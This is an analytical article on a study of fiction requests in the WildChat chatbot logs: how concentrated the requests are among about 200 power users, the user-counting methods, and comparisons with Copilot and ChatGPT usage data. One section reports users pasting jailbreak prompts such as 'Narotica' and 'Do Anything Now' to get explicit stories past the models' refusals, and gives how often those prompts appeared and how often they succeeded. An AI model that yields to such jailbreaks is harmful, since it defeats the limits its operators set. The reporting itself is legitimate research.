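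Others have objected that Chiang treats prompting as something a person does once. The Common Reader, a literary newsletter, replied that a model makes very different choices depending on the prompt, and that a user can keep prompting. Chiang had partly conceded this for pictures. He mentioned the film director Bennett Miller, who generated more than 100,000 images with OpenAI's DALL-E 2 to get the twenty in an exhibition, and he was willing to call someone with that much control over the work an artist. He found it harder to picture a program that would give a novelist the same control.

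Some WildChat users were as persistent as Miller. According to Chiang, Miller's work was art because he revised the images in detail and threw nearly all of them away. The chat records contain users' revisions but not which versions they chose, so nobody can tell whether a user with a thousand versions of a story had a favourite.

### The rules on erotic text

How much erotica people ask for, and how much they get, depends partly on what the chatbot will write. OpenAI had trained the models behind WildChat to refuse explicit requests, but they didn't always refuse. Some users pasted in a jailbreak, a prompt designed to make a model ignore its rules. Zhao and colleagues looked at the seven most prominent ones, many of them exact copies of text circulating online. One called "Narotica", a prompt for explicit interactive stories, appeared 3,903 times from 211 addresses. The filters flagged about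 62% of the replies to it as explicit or offensive, compared with 16% for the older and better-known "Do Anything Now".

OpenAI updated its models on 27 June 2023, and the share of toxic replies fell sharply around then. Even so, Deshmukh and colleagues found that the models in the later release refused only about 23% of explicit story prompts, compared with 1.9% of other story prompts.

Gupta and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that ChatGPT's limits on such content might "soon be relaxed". They were referring to a plan to allow erotica for age-verified adults, which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had announced in October 2025. The plan drew immediate criticism, and Altman defended it on X, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’* (2025). According to TechSpot, he said the plan would not turn ChatGPT into a porn generator. The feature,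 which became known as "adult mode", was due in the first quarter of 2026.

But the plan had already stalled by the time the paper came out. OpenAI had delayed the mode twice and, in late March 2026, put it on hold indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) describes pushback from inside and outside the company. Critics feared that a sexual chatbot would encourage unhealthy attachments and expose minors to sexual content, according to a *Financial Times* report quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI is No Longer Working on ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*. OpenAI itself said it wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026), and told reporters it was concentrating on other products.

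On 18 August 2026 OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for people it identifies as 13 to 17, with tighter limits on explicit sexual content, among other things. Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, took this as an admission that the company could make the adult version safer too. On 6 September the Brazilian newspaper Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) ("ChatGPT considers allowing an adult content option") reported that the adult mode had no launch date and that existing restrictions on erotic text still applied.

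People who want AI-written erotica can get it without waiting for OpenAI. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has looser rules and a "Spicy" mode. Services such as RedQuill and My Spicy Vanilla only write erotic stories to order, and they advertise themselves as private and unfiltered. Some of the people who once pasted "Narotica" into a free research chatbot have probably moved to services like these, where outside researchers can't count them.

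## How many people are the 2%, and how firm is the figure?

The 2% are probably about 200 people, though Gupta and colleagues do not give that number. They started with 12,947 hashed addresses, merged those that seemed to belong to the same person, and estimated that there were 10,082 users.

### From addresses to people

Somebody who uses the chatbot at home, in a café and at a library appears in WildChat as three addresses. To count such a person as one user, Gupta and colleagues linked addresses in the same state that had sent nearly the same prompt. They compared only prompts of more than 30 characters, presumably because strangers often type the same few words. If the writer of the time-travel romance sent one version from home and a slightly different one from a library in the same state, they would count the two addresses as one user.

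A program needs some way to tell that two prompts are nearly the same when a few words differ. The usual way is to compute an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model produces from a text, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Gupta and colleagues used a small free model called all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which turns each text into 384 numbers. One can picture the list as an arrow in a space with 384 dimensions. Two versions of the romance point in almost the same direction, and a question about tax forms points somewhere else. The distance between two texts depends on the angle between their arrows:

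cosine distance = 1 − cos(angle)

The distance is 0 when the arrows point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles.

A second program, DBSCAN, then sorts the prompts into clusters. Gupta and colleagues set it to count two prompts as neighbours if they are within a distance of 0.1, an angle of about 26 degrees, and to require at least two prompts for a cluster. They give these settings for their analysis of repeated prompts, and very probably used the same ones for merging addresses.

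With a minimum of two, clusters grow like chains. If prompt A is close to B and B is close to C, all three go into one cluster, even if A and C are not close. This keeps the first and last versions of a story together when a user edits it a little every day. Addresses merge the same way. If one address shares a prompt with a second, and the second shares a different prompt with a third, all three count as one user. A single false match can therefore join two unrelated groups of addresses.

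### Whether the 10,082 are all users or only fiction users

It is unclear from the table whether the two counts cover everyone who used the chatbot in English or only those who asked for fiction, but the other figures point clearly to fiction. Zhao and colleagues counted 204,736 addresses in the whole first release, and slightly over half of the text was in English. If all the English conversations had come from only 12,947 addresses, each address would have averaged about 44, compared with five in the whole dataset.

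A footnote also estimates that 4,413 users had at least two fiction conversations. If the 10,082 were all the English-speaking users, 44% of them would have asked for fiction at least twice. That would be hard to reconcile with fiction falling to 7.1% when each user counts once, unless those 4,413 people used the chatbot overwhelmingly for other things. Counting the addresses in the fiction collection that Gupta and colleagues released would settle the question.

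The same footnote explains why the paper has two different groups of power users. The repetition figures cover the top 2% of those 4,413 people, which is 88 users. The 80% figure is based on all 10,082 people who asked for fiction, and 2% of that group is 202 users.

### What the 2% and the other 98% did

Eighty percent of the 195,271 fiction conversations is about 156,200, or roughly 775 for each of the 202 power users. The remaining 9,880 people had about four each.

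The average of four hides another division. If 4,413 people had two or more fiction conversations, the other 5,669 had exactly one. Subtracting them leaves this picture:

| Group | Estimated users | Fiction conversations | Average per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 2% | 202 | about 156,200 | about 775 |
| Others with at least two | 4,211 | about 33,400 | about 8 |
| Only one | 5,669 | 5,669 | 1 |

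So more than half of the people who asked for fiction did it once and, as far as the addresses show, never again.

Users in the group averaged 775 conversations each over almost 13 months, or about two a day, a rate a person could keep up without automation. The writer of the time-travel romance, with more than 900 conversations in eleven months, was a little above that average.

The childbirth stories don't explain the whole result, though the news coverage could give that impression. Suppose one person was responsible for all 22,381 conversations about *Doki Doki Literature Club!*, which is probably an overestimate. If that person were excluded, the other 201 power users would still account for about 77% of the remaining fiction.

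### How unequal this is

The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, works just as well for conversations. It is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one person has nearly everything. The calculation ranks users from least to most active and plots the share of all conversations held by the bottom 10%, the bottom 20% and so on. Perfect equality gives a straight diagonal line. In practice the curve falls below the diagonal, and the Gini coefficient is the area between the two divided by the whole area under the diagonal.

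With only the headline figure to go on, the simplest assumption is that everyone in the top 2% had the same number of conversations, and that everyone else had the same smaller number. The coefficient is then just the difference between the two percentages:

Gini = 0.80 − 0.02 = 0.78

This is the lowest value consistent with the headline, because any inequality within the two groups raises it. Counting people with a single conversation as a separate group, as in the table, already raises it to 0.86.

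The Pareto distribution offers another way to fill in the missing detail. It describes many quantities concentrated among a few people, and it underlies the saying that 20% of people own 80% of the wealth. In a Pareto distribution, the share held by the top fraction *p* of users is *p* raised to a fixed power *k*. If the top 2% account for 80% of the conversations, then 0.02^*k* = 0.80, so *k* is about 0.057. The top 20% would then account for 0.20^0.057, or about 91%. The usual 80/20 rule describes a much less concentrated distribution, in which the top 2% would account for only 58%.

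The figures published by Gupta and colleagues fit a Pareto distribution fairly well, although the researchers do not claim that their users follow one. With this *k*, each time the number of conversations doubles, the share of users who had at least that many falls by slightly more than half. About 48% of users should therefore have had at least two, and 44% did. Whatever the exact distribution, the table shows that the top 20% must have held between about 87% and 95%, so the 91% is off by at most about four percentage points.

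The Pareto curve also suggests that "power user" is a loose term here. If usage followed the curve even among the heaviest users, about 40 fiction conversations, fewer than one a week, would have been enough to enter the top 2%. Many of the 200 may have been ordinary enthusiasts, with a few dozen extremely heavy users raising the average.

### From 34% to 7.1%

The concentration matters most for the claim that a third of the conversations involved fiction. If 99 people each ask a chatbot one question about cooking, and one other person starts 51 conversations asking for stories, fiction makes up 34% of the conversations even though only 1% of the users wanted any. Gupta and colleagues removed this effect by counting one conversation per user, which gave 7.1%.

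A rougher calculation gives a similar answer. Removing only the top 2%'s fiction leaves about 39,000 fiction conversations out of 417,000, or 9.4%. Most of the fall in fiction's share therefore comes from the same 200 or so people.

Both percentages are correct, but they answer different questions. The 34% describes what the chatbot was doing, which is what matters to someone who trains a model on WildChat or pays for the computing. The 7.1% describes what a typical user was doing. Pick a user at random, then pick one of that user's conversations, and the chance that it involves fiction is about one in fourteen. (The classifier's mistakes could make the true figure nearer 6%.)

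Neither figure is the share of people who *ever* asked for a story. Someone with one story request and nine programming questions has only a one-in-ten chance of being counted as a fiction user in the smaller sample, so the share who asked at least once must be higher than 7.1%, unless nobody mixed fiction with anything else. The correction also gives someone who typed "hello" and left the same weight as someone who came back every week, which may be too much weight for a question about habits.

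In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson studied the later release of WildChat and classed 21.6% of conversations by people active on ten days or fewer as creative writing and editing. This is three times the 7.1%, although these were mostly light users. Their category also includes poems, songs and advice on a user's own writing, and their data covers other languages and several later months. Still, the gap is wide enough that the 7.1% should not be treated as a firm figure for ordinary users.

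Hicke and Tomlinson found that creative writing was less common among their most active users, at 14.9%, which seems to contradict the main finding of Gupta and colleagues. A filter probably explains the difference. Hicke and Tomlinson removed every address with more than 161 conversations because it was likely to be a shared network. This would have excluded anyone with about as many conversations as the average user in the top 2%, unless their conversations were spread over several addresses.

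### What could be wrong with the count

Some of the power users may be several people, because a household, a university or a mobile network can put many users behind one address. When that happens, the count of people is too low and the measured concentration is too high. Shared addresses probably aren't the main explanation for the heaviest users, since many people at one university are unlikely to all ask for the same childbirth scene. They are a bigger concern when the stories attributed to one user have little in common.

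A fairly large error of this kind would change the 2% figure, but a small minority of users would still account for most of the fiction. If each of the 202 power users were really two people, about 4% of users would account for 80% of the fiction. If each were five people, it would be about 9%.

The opposite error occurs when one person has several addresses that the merging fails to join. Zhao and colleagues found that some addresses changed in the middle of a conversation. The merging can repair such a split only if the user stays in one state and sends a similar prompt from both addresses, so it works best for people who repeat themselves. A heavy user who wants a new story every day may remain split into several moderate ones. This makes the fiction look more evenly spread than it is. It also pushes the 7.1% up if fiction lovers are split more often than other people, because each fragment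 contributes its own conversation. (Splitting light users has a smaller effect the other way, since it adds more people with hardly any conversations.)

Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, identified WildChat's users differently, treating each address as one user. In a subset of 211,414 conversations, they found 2,032 long-term users, defined as people with at least ten conversations spread over at least 15 days. Half of these had 14 conversations or fewer. The subset is too different for a strict comparison, but these figures show that an average of 775 is far above ordinary regular use.

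*From Chat Logs to Collective Insights* (2025) combined the address with the technical details that the browser sends. This separates two flatmates with different computers but counts one person with a laptop and a phone as two. *PromptPrint* (2026), which tried to recognise people by how they write prompts, used the addresses as labels and warns that shared and changing addresses make those labels noisy. Its approach might help check the power users by testing whether the prompts from a busy address read like one writer's work.

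Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their method can merge strangers. Many people paste in the same ready-made prompt, and two people in the same state who do so are counted as one user. The jailbreak "Do Anything Now" appeared in WildChat from 531 addresses. A big state such as California could easily contain several of them, and because matches form chains, they could all be counted as a single person. Long templates make this more likely because the MiniLM model by default processes only roughly the first 200 words of a text, so two prompts with the same long opening look identical even if the requests at the end differ.

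False merges exaggerate the concentration by creating power users who do not exist, but the effect is limited. The merging removed only 2,865 addresses, so if every merge were wrong, there would be 12,947 users and the top 2% would be 259 people. The seven best-known jailbreaks appeared 9,845 times. Even if every appearance were a separate fiction conversation wrongly credited to a power user, removing them would lower the 80% to about 75%. This test is incomplete because a false merge also adds a stranger's other conversations, and other templates exist.

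A "user" may also be a script that sends prompts automatically. Hicke and Tomlinson found that 39% of the later release consists of conversations whose first 500 characters match those of at least 99 others. Nine of the ten most common templates belong to the late spikes, which came after the fiction study's data ends. The other is a request for Midjourney picture descriptions, which Gupta and colleagues had filtered out.

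The first release is also repetitive. *From Chat Logs to Collective Insights* reports that removing near-duplicates cut it from about 990,000 conversations to 520,000. Some of the duplicates must come from people asking for the same story again, and some may come from scripts. Scripts that request stories would raise both the 34% and the share of the top 2%, while any other scripts would lower the 34% because their conversations still count in the total. The most prolific fiction user often revised the prompt using part of the chatbot's last reply, which looks more like a person than a script.

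The last difficulty is that people divide their stories into conversations in different ways, which would be a problem even if every user were known by name. Someone who continues a saga for fifty prompts in one chat adds one conversation to the count, while someone who opens a new chat fifty times to get a better version of one scene adds fifty. Deshmukh and colleagues dealt with this in their follow-up by grouping related prompts into 24,291 "edit trees", each starting from one base story and branching as the user changes it.

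Counting conversations therefore exaggerates how much of the variety comes from power users, who repeat themselves more than others. The average repetition rate is 69% for the heaviest users and 42% for everyone with at least two conversations. If those rates applied to all the conversations in each group, the top 2% would account for roughly two-thirds of the distinct story ideas, compared with four-fifths of the conversations. Their true share of the ideas may be even lower, because the ten most prolific users repeated themselves even more.

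## Do a few people produce most of the fiction on other chatbots too?

A few people probably produce most of the fiction on other chatbots too, but only the companies that run those chatbots can show it. At most, they publish what share of their traffic is requests for fiction, not how many people make those requests. A million requests could come from a million people asking once each or from a thousand people asking a thousand times each. Gupta and colleagues concede that they can't settle the question, but they think it likely that similar users are "compulsively generating fiction" with ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini.

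Public studies are more useful for judging how unusual WildChat's users are, which gives some idea of which findings would hold on a bigger service.

### WildChat and Bing Copilot compared

In May 2026, Hicke and Tomlinson ran the most direct test, comparing WildChat with the logs of Bing Copilot, the chatbot Microsoft attached to its search engine. Hicke did the work during an internship at Microsoft Research. Unlike WildChat, the Bing Copilot logs have account logins and cookies, which identify returning users.

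Hicke and Tomlinson wanted to follow people from their first conversation onwards, but the logs don't mark first conversations. They took the English-language logs from January to September 2024 and dropped anyone who had used the chatbot in the first three months, assuming that most people who appeared after March were new. That left six months of data. Most users came on only a few days, so a random sample would have contained few regulars. To include enough regulars, they drew about 250 users who were active on exactly one day, 250 who were active on two, and so on up to 50 days or more. This gave them 11,905 users and 812,650 conversations. A separate sample of about 1,000 conversations a day showed what Copilot's users were doing as a whole.

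For WildChat, they had to count each hashed IP address as one user. Their filter for shared networks removed 3,099 addresses from the later release. These were 0.17% of all addresses but held 21% of the conversations, which gives some idea of how concentrated that release is. Many were probably offices, universities or mobile networks, but the filter also excludes the kind of heavy user the fiction study is known for.

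Hicke and Tomlinson warn that the unreliable addresses may partly explain why light and heavy users look so alike in WildChat. The overall contrast between the two services doesn't depend on telling users apart.

That contrast is large. WildChat's users most resemble the heaviest users of Copilot, those active on 26 days or more. Hicke and Tomlinson measured the resemblance with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two lists of shares, such as the share of conversations about programming, travel, health and so on. If *P* and *Q* are the two lists and *M* is their average, then

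JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ KL(*P* ‖ *M*) + ½ KL(*Q* ‖ *M*)

where KL is a standard measure of how poorly one list stands in for another. Identical lists score 0, and the score rises as they differ. On subject matter, WildChat scored 0.28 against Copilot's light users (active on ten days or fewer) and 0.19 against its heavy ones. On the purpose of the conversation, such as looking up a fact or generating a text, the scores were 0.34 and 0.26. The heavy users are the nearer match, though still not a close one.

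Creative writing made up 21.6% of the conversations of WildChat's light users, about six times the 3.5% share among Copilot's light users. But Copilot is an unusual baseline for fiction, because many people used it as a search engine. At the start of the study period, 62% of its conversations were simple factual lookups, and another 5% came from people trying to reach a website, for instance by typing "facebook". Some of the sixfold gap therefore comes from people using Copilot for search.

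The Copilot logs also contain some evidence about concentration. The number of days people used the chatbot followed a power law, like the Pareto distribution, but with a cutoff that makes the highest counts rarer, as they must be in a 183-day study. So Copilot, too, had many occasional users and a few very persistent ones.

Creative writing was also more common among heavy users, at 6.4% of conversations compared with 3.5% among light users. Heavy users therefore accounted for a larger share of creative writing conversations than of all Copilot conversations. This is the closest thing to public evidence that the WildChat pattern exists on a mainstream chatbot, but it is fairly weak, because creative writing was a small part of even heavy users' conversations and the study doesn't separate out people who came mainly for stories.

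Hicke and Tomlinson's main finding was that people who became heavy users of Copilot already behaved differently in their early conversations, and that individuals changed little after that. If the same is true of fiction, most heavy fiction users already have a taste for it when they start using a chatbot, and casual users are unlikely to become heavy ones. This is an extrapolation, because the study tracked broad subjects, not individual kinds of story.

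### How much fiction people ask ChatGPT for

*How People Use ChatGPT*, the working paper by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues behind OpenAI's usage report of September 2025, found a much lower share of fiction than any figure from WildChat. A language model sorted ChatGPT messages into 24 kinds of request, and 1.4% were requests to write fiction, as Orland reported in *What do people actually use ChatGPT for?* (2025). Games and role play made up another 0.4%, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*.

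ChatGPT's traffic is 2.5 billion messages a day, so even 1.4% of it is 35 million messages. By comparison, Gupta and colleagues' entire collection, gathered over 13 months, contains 195,271 fiction conversations.

Part of the gap between 1.4% and 34% comes from what each study counted as fiction. OpenAI's instructions to its model define the category as "crafting poems, stories, or fictional content", so it includes more than stories. Its examples include a sonnet about time and a rap in the style of Drake. But the category is narrower than Gupta and colleagues' definition in another way, because each message gets only one label. Their example of fanfiction, "What if Arya was a Lady?", could easily be labeled as creative ideas or specific information instead.

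Fiction's share also depends on whether a study counts messages or conversations. OpenAI classified single messages, with the earlier part of the conversation as context, because many people keep one long conversation going and switch between subjects. Suppose one person opens fifty new chats to get fifty versions of a scene, while another asks fifty questions about taxes in a single chat. Fiction makes up half of their combined use if you count messages, but 98% if you count conversations. Since WildChat's heaviest fiction users tended to start over in new conversations, counting conversations raises fiction's share there.

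*How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) removed one of these differences by applying OpenAI's categories to WildChat. Of the 37,845 Australian conversations in the later release, 8.5% were requests to write fiction, again about six times the figure for the mainstream service. The agreement with the Copilot comparison is partly luck, since the two studies used different categories, periods and services. Still, together they are strong evidence that WildChat's users asked for fiction unusually often.

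If dividing by six is roughly right, the 34% found in WildChat under the broad definition would be about 6% on a mainstream chatbot. This is a guess and could be far off, but it is better than assuming that a third of ChatGPT conversations involve make-believe.

The Australian figure has its own problems. Ma and colleagues relied on OpenAI's earlier validation of the labels instead of checking them by hand. Australia may not resemble the rest of WildChat. In Ma and colleagues' samples, 41% of British conversations were work-related, compared with 61% of Australian and 84% of Chinese ones. They also note that the public version of the data excludes conversations flagged as toxic. Excluding such conversations from Gupta and colleagues' data would lower the 34% figure to about 27%. Because only about 200 people produced most of the English fiction, a country's figure could depend heavily on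 whether any of them lived there.

| Service and users | What the study counted | Category | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, English, first release | Conversations | Any fiction, broadly defined | 34% |
| The same, each user counted once | One conversation per user | Any fiction, broadly defined | 7.1% |
| WildChat, later release, light users | Conversations | Creative writing and editing | 21.6% |
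| WildChat, later release, Australia | Conversations | Stories, poems and songs | 8.5% |
| Bing Copilot, light users | Conversations | Creative writing and editing | 3.5% |
| Bing Copilot, heavy users | Conversations | Creative writing and editing | 6.4% |
| ChatGPT | Messages | Stories, poems and songs | 1.4% |
| ChatGPT | Messages | Games and role play | 0.4% |

Ma and colleagues also report a rise in "self-expression", OpenAI's heading for small talk, personal reflection, games and role play. In the Australian conversations it stayed mostly below 10% until late 2024 and then reached 60% in June 2025. Automated prompts seem a more likely cause than the one Ma and colleagues suggest, which is that people broadened their use of ChatGPT as they grew familiar with it. Hicke and Tomlinson traced the spikes in the later WildChat data to such prompts. The most common template, with 200,698 conversations,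 describes the model as an AI named Zexy chatting in a group for the online game Blockman Go. Somebody had apparently connected a game chat to the free chatbot. A program that forwards each remark as a new conversation would produce a lot of very short small talk, and the Australian small talk averaged 1.05 turns per conversation. Such templates would have to be removed before the later release could be used as evidence of a boom in role play.

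OpenAI has continued to publish usage data under the name Signals. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), updated on 26 October, covers messages from personal accounts up to September 2026. In the first version, the public files combined the 24 kinds of request into seven broad topics. They counted fiction under "Writing", along with translation and email editing, and role play under self-expression, so files like these can't show whether the 1.4% has risen since 2025.

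Chatbot use also varies by country. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a separate study with the same title as OpenAI's paper, examined conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Health and wellness was the most common personal use in all four countries, but creative writing stood out only in Nigeria. In Pakistan, the distinctive uses were translation between Urdu and English and questions about religion.

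### Chatbots that exist for fiction

Almost everything on a service such as Character.AI, where users create and talk to invented characters, is fiction of a kind, so its share is hardly worth measuring. Gupta and colleagues cite a figure of more than 20 million monthly users for Character.AI, more than half of them from the two youngest generations. Much of the demand for interactive stories may therefore never have reached ChatGPT. OpenAI's first Signals release also excluded anyone who hadn't declared an age of at least 18.

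Interviews and forum posts show that many of these people do something close to what WildChat's fiction users did. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people on Character.AI, found that some used it alongside Wattpad, a site for reading and publishing amateur fiction. One 14-year-old made characters for role play, but also used them to vent and sometimes just to create chaos. In *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), which draws on Reddit posts, users describe replaying plots they had seen, trying other endings, and putting a troubled television character through therapy. Others used the chatbot to get past writer's block.

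Role play also appears on general chatbots, where it is concentrated in companionship. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) sorted people's exchanges by whether they treated ChatGPT as an assistant, an adviser or a companion. Companionship was the least common use, though it grew over time, and 43.3% of it was role play. People also use dedicated companion apps for both companionship and role play. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) sorted chats donated by users and found collaborative storytelling and role play as a separate topic, alongside emotional support. One summarised example is a romance between members of two fantasy species.

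These studies show that interest in interactive fiction is common, but they provide little evidence of how unevenly it is spread. People who post about a chatbot on Reddit or volunteer for a study are probably keener than average, so even a perfect count of their stories would be misleading about users as a whole. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer, are even harder to study because this use may leave no record with any company.

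### Whether the companies leave out erotica

Gupta and colleagues complain that OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports never mention erotic conversations. OpenAI has published its 24 labels, and none concerns sex. An erotic story would count as fiction and an erotic chat as role play, while a question about sex might go under health or relationships.

One of the report's examples of games and role play is a user who wants the chatbot to be an "AI girlfriend". The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched* mentioned this when it reported the 0.4%, and also cited Sam Altman's statement to reporters that the proportion of people using ChatGPT for "parasocial relationships" was "very small". The 0.4% can't confirm this, because Altman was talking about people and OpenAI counted messages. United Nations University treats the two as equivalent when it concludes from message shares that most users treat ChatGPT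 as a tool and not a friend. The people who sent the role-play messages would be far fewer than 0.4% of users if a few devoted users sent them all, but could be 5% if many people tried role play now and then.

The complaint is correct about the omission, but "not forthright" suggests that OpenAI had a number and withheld it, and the published method could not have produced one. OpenAI chose that method, though, and had an obvious alternative. It could have gotten at least a rough figure by running its own Moderation tool, one of the two filters behind WildChat's "toxic" label, on a sample of ChatGPT messages.

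Microsoft's researchers, Hicke and Tomlinson, did include an "adult" category, for searching for, consuming or producing pornography. It accounted for 0.6% of conversations among Copilot's light users and 0.2% among its heavy users. But even an explicit category can miss most of the erotica. The same method found only 0.4% among WildChat's light users, whereas Deshmukh and colleagues labelled 8.5% of prompts in the later release as explicit. Deshmukh and colleagues used a broad definition and counted prompts rather than conversations, but those differences don't fully explain a twentyfold gap. The rest is most likely because Hicke and Tomlinson gave each conversation a single subject, so an erotic story could be counted as creative writing instead.

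A company could avoid the problem in its usage reports by classifying separately whether a message is fiction and whether it is explicit, as Gupta and colleagues did. Until a company does that, its low figures for "adult" or "role play" are poor evidence that few people want erotic stories.

### Whether the imbalance is peculiar to chatbots

The pattern of a small group doing most of the work is not new. According to an old rule of thumb about online communities, 1% of members create most of the content, 9% contribute occasionally and 90% only read. Gupta and colleagues cite the literary scholars Aarthi Vadde and Richard So, who describe power users as central to the fanfiction site Archive of Our Own because "it is their work that populates the site". They also cite Karl Berglund's study of audiobook listeners, which uses the term "superusers" for people who get through a great many different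 books. Gupta and colleagues don't give the top 2%'s share of stories or listening in either case, so these comparisons show only a loose similarity.

The rule of thumb differs from the WildChat result because its 1% is a share of everyone, including people who only read, whereas the study's estimated 10,082 users had all asked for fiction at least once. Without the 90% who only read, the rule's 1% becomes 10% of contributors. In WildChat, 2% of the users who asked for fiction produced 80% of it. By that comparison, WildChat's fiction was more concentrated than contributions to an ordinary forum, though the rule is only a rough benchmark.

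A plausible reason is that few other hobbies let an enthusiast run up a high count with so little effort. A fanfiction writer needs hours or weeks for each story, and an audiobook listener has only so many hours in a day, but a chatbot user can ask for another version in seconds and doesn't have to read all of it.

The heavy users look much less extreme when measured in words. The top 2% averaged 775 fiction conversations each over 13 months. With three replies per conversation and 385 words per reply, a user with that average would have received about 900,000 words. That is between four and five Harry Potter novels, which Gupta and colleagues put at 197,000 words on average. Many keen readers of novels or fanfiction read more than that in a year.

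People who tried the chatbot once out of curiosity explain little of the imbalance. Without the 5,669 people who had a single fiction conversation, the same 202 power users make up 4.6% of the remaining users and still account for 82% of the fiction.

### What would carry over to a bigger service

The finding most likely to hold on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is that a small, very active group of fiction users exists. The absence of such a group would be surprising, given how uneven use of Copilot was and how common this pattern is elsewhere online. The 34% figure almost certainly doesn't apply to these services, because both comparisons with mainstream services found far less creative writing there.

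The 2% and 80% figures are harder to judge, because WildChat could overstate or understate how concentrated fiction is among ChatGPT users. Free access without ChatGPT's usage limits probably attracted people who wanted an unusual number of stories, which would make fiction more concentrated in WildChat than on ChatGPT. But ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, many of whom may ask for a birthday poem once a year. Each of them counts as a fiction user but adds almost nothing to the total. With enough such people, the top 2% of ChatGPT's fiction users could account for even more than 80% of its fiction.

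OpenAI could settle the question by publishing a small table of how many users sent one fiction request in a month, two to ten, eleven to a hundred, and so on. Protecting users' privacy would be manageable. The company already adds enough random noise to its published figures to hide whether any single message was in the sample. If the table counted messages, hiding a person who sent a thousand of them would take much more noise. A table that counts people needs less, because adding or removing one person changes a single entry by one, however many stories that person asked for.

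## Why would someone ask for the same story thousands of times?

The most prolific fiction user in WildChat wrote prompts as scripts. Gupta and colleagues print one in which Natsuki realises in the school clubroom that her baby is coming two months early. Her friends try to calm her and ask whether anyone has a phone, and the prompt stops in the middle of one of her lines. GPT-3.5 finished the line, had another girl find a phone and call an ambulance, and ended with a paramedic announcing a healthy baby girl. The user probably did not invent the premise, since Natsuki's pregnancy also appears in other fan stories and fan art.

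The user often sent the same prompt again in a new conversation. At some point the prompt usually got longer, typically because the user had added part of the chatbot's last reply. Gupta and colleagues say only that there were "thousands" of attempts. They count 22,381 conversations about *Doki Doki Literature Club!* but don't say how many belong to this user, so that figure is best treated as a rough upper limit.

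The paper's example of a story cycler, by contrast, kept leaving one story and coming back to it. This user wrote the time-travel romance in which a news editor named Meredith Lexington wants to undo her parents' forced marriage. The user had more than 900 conversations in eleven months, most of them within a few weeks, and only a few dozen were for the romance. Between those, the user asked for a poem about blue skies, a fake news article about a McDonald's milkshake that poisons people, and a story based on a Korean television drama, then went back to Meredith thirteen times in a row. The actor Matthew Broderick appears in more than 200 of the conversations, in one of them as a character's father.

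The Meredith prompts look like drafts. Within an hour of the first version, the user had added the mother's school, a solution to the murder mystery and a love story. A version from the following week explains why Meredith wants to meet her parents when they were young. The scarf she buys is magical in only some versions.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the line between the two types is blurry. They adapted the types from the literary scholar Karl Berglund, who sorted audiobook listeners by how long they listened and how many different books they tried. The chatbot types have no such cut-offs, so nobody can say how many WildChat users belong to either.

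### Why one prompt gives many endings

Sending the same prompt twice would be pointless if the chatbot gave the same answer each time. It doesn't, because a language model has no ending stored for each prompt. As Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, explain, the model is a probability distribution over the next token (a word or part of a word), given all the text so far:

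P(next token | all the tokens so far)

The program draws one token at random from this distribution, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the reply is finished.

Suppose a scene has reached the words "Sayori reached for the", and the model gives "phone" a probability of 0.6, "door" 0.3 and "towel" 0.1 (all invented numbers). The computer picks a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below 0.6, the next word is "phone". If it is from 0.6 to 0.9, the next word is "door", and if it is above 0.9, the next word is "towel". That choice changes the probabilities of the words that follow. If "phone" is followed by "and" with probability 0.7 and by "but" with probability 0.3, then the version in which she reaches for the phone but something goes wrong has a probability of 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18.

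These small chances compound over a whole reply. Even if the model had a 98% chance of choosing the most likely word at every step, its chance of doing so throughout an average reply of 385 words would be 0.98^385, or about 1 in 2,400.

A setting called temperature controls how much the replies vary. The program raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, the three words above would have probabilities of about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At a temperature close to 0, Sayori would reach for the phone almost every time.

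Shanahan and colleagues use a game of twenty questions to show that the model settles nothing in advance. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, questions it, then gives up and asks for the answer. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers.

But different words can still tell the same story. Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes in AI*, gave GPT-4 the opening of a very short story by Franz Kafka, in which a lost man asks a policeman the way to the station, and had it continue the story 100 times at a temperature of 1. The policeman tells the man to take the second left in 50 versions and the second right in 18, and 16 versions mention a bakery. None resembles Kafka's ending, in which the policeman tells the man to give it up and turns away.

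Xu and colleagues then tested 100 stories, some written by people and others by GPT-4 or another model, LLaMA-3. They cut each story off at various points, had a model write other continuations, and measured the share that contained an event similar to one in the original plot. They scored each event by the negative logarithm of that share, giving more weight to repeats in continuations written from only a little of the story. An event found in half of the continuations scores about 0.7, and one found in 1% scores 4.6. The models' stories contained many events that recurred in the continuations, sometimes even across the two models, while the plots of the human stories rarely recurred.

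Gupta and colleagues write of endless permutations "none of which end the same way twice". That is true of the wording, but the Kafka experiment makes it doubtful for the plot. The childbirth prompt probably leaves even less room for variation, because it is long and the characters are already looking for a phone. A user who wanted an ending that turns up in 1% of replies would need 69 tries to have an even chance of seeing it once, and about 300 for a 95% chance.

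### How repetitive the heavy users were

The case that repetition is common among heavy users rests mainly on the repetition rate:

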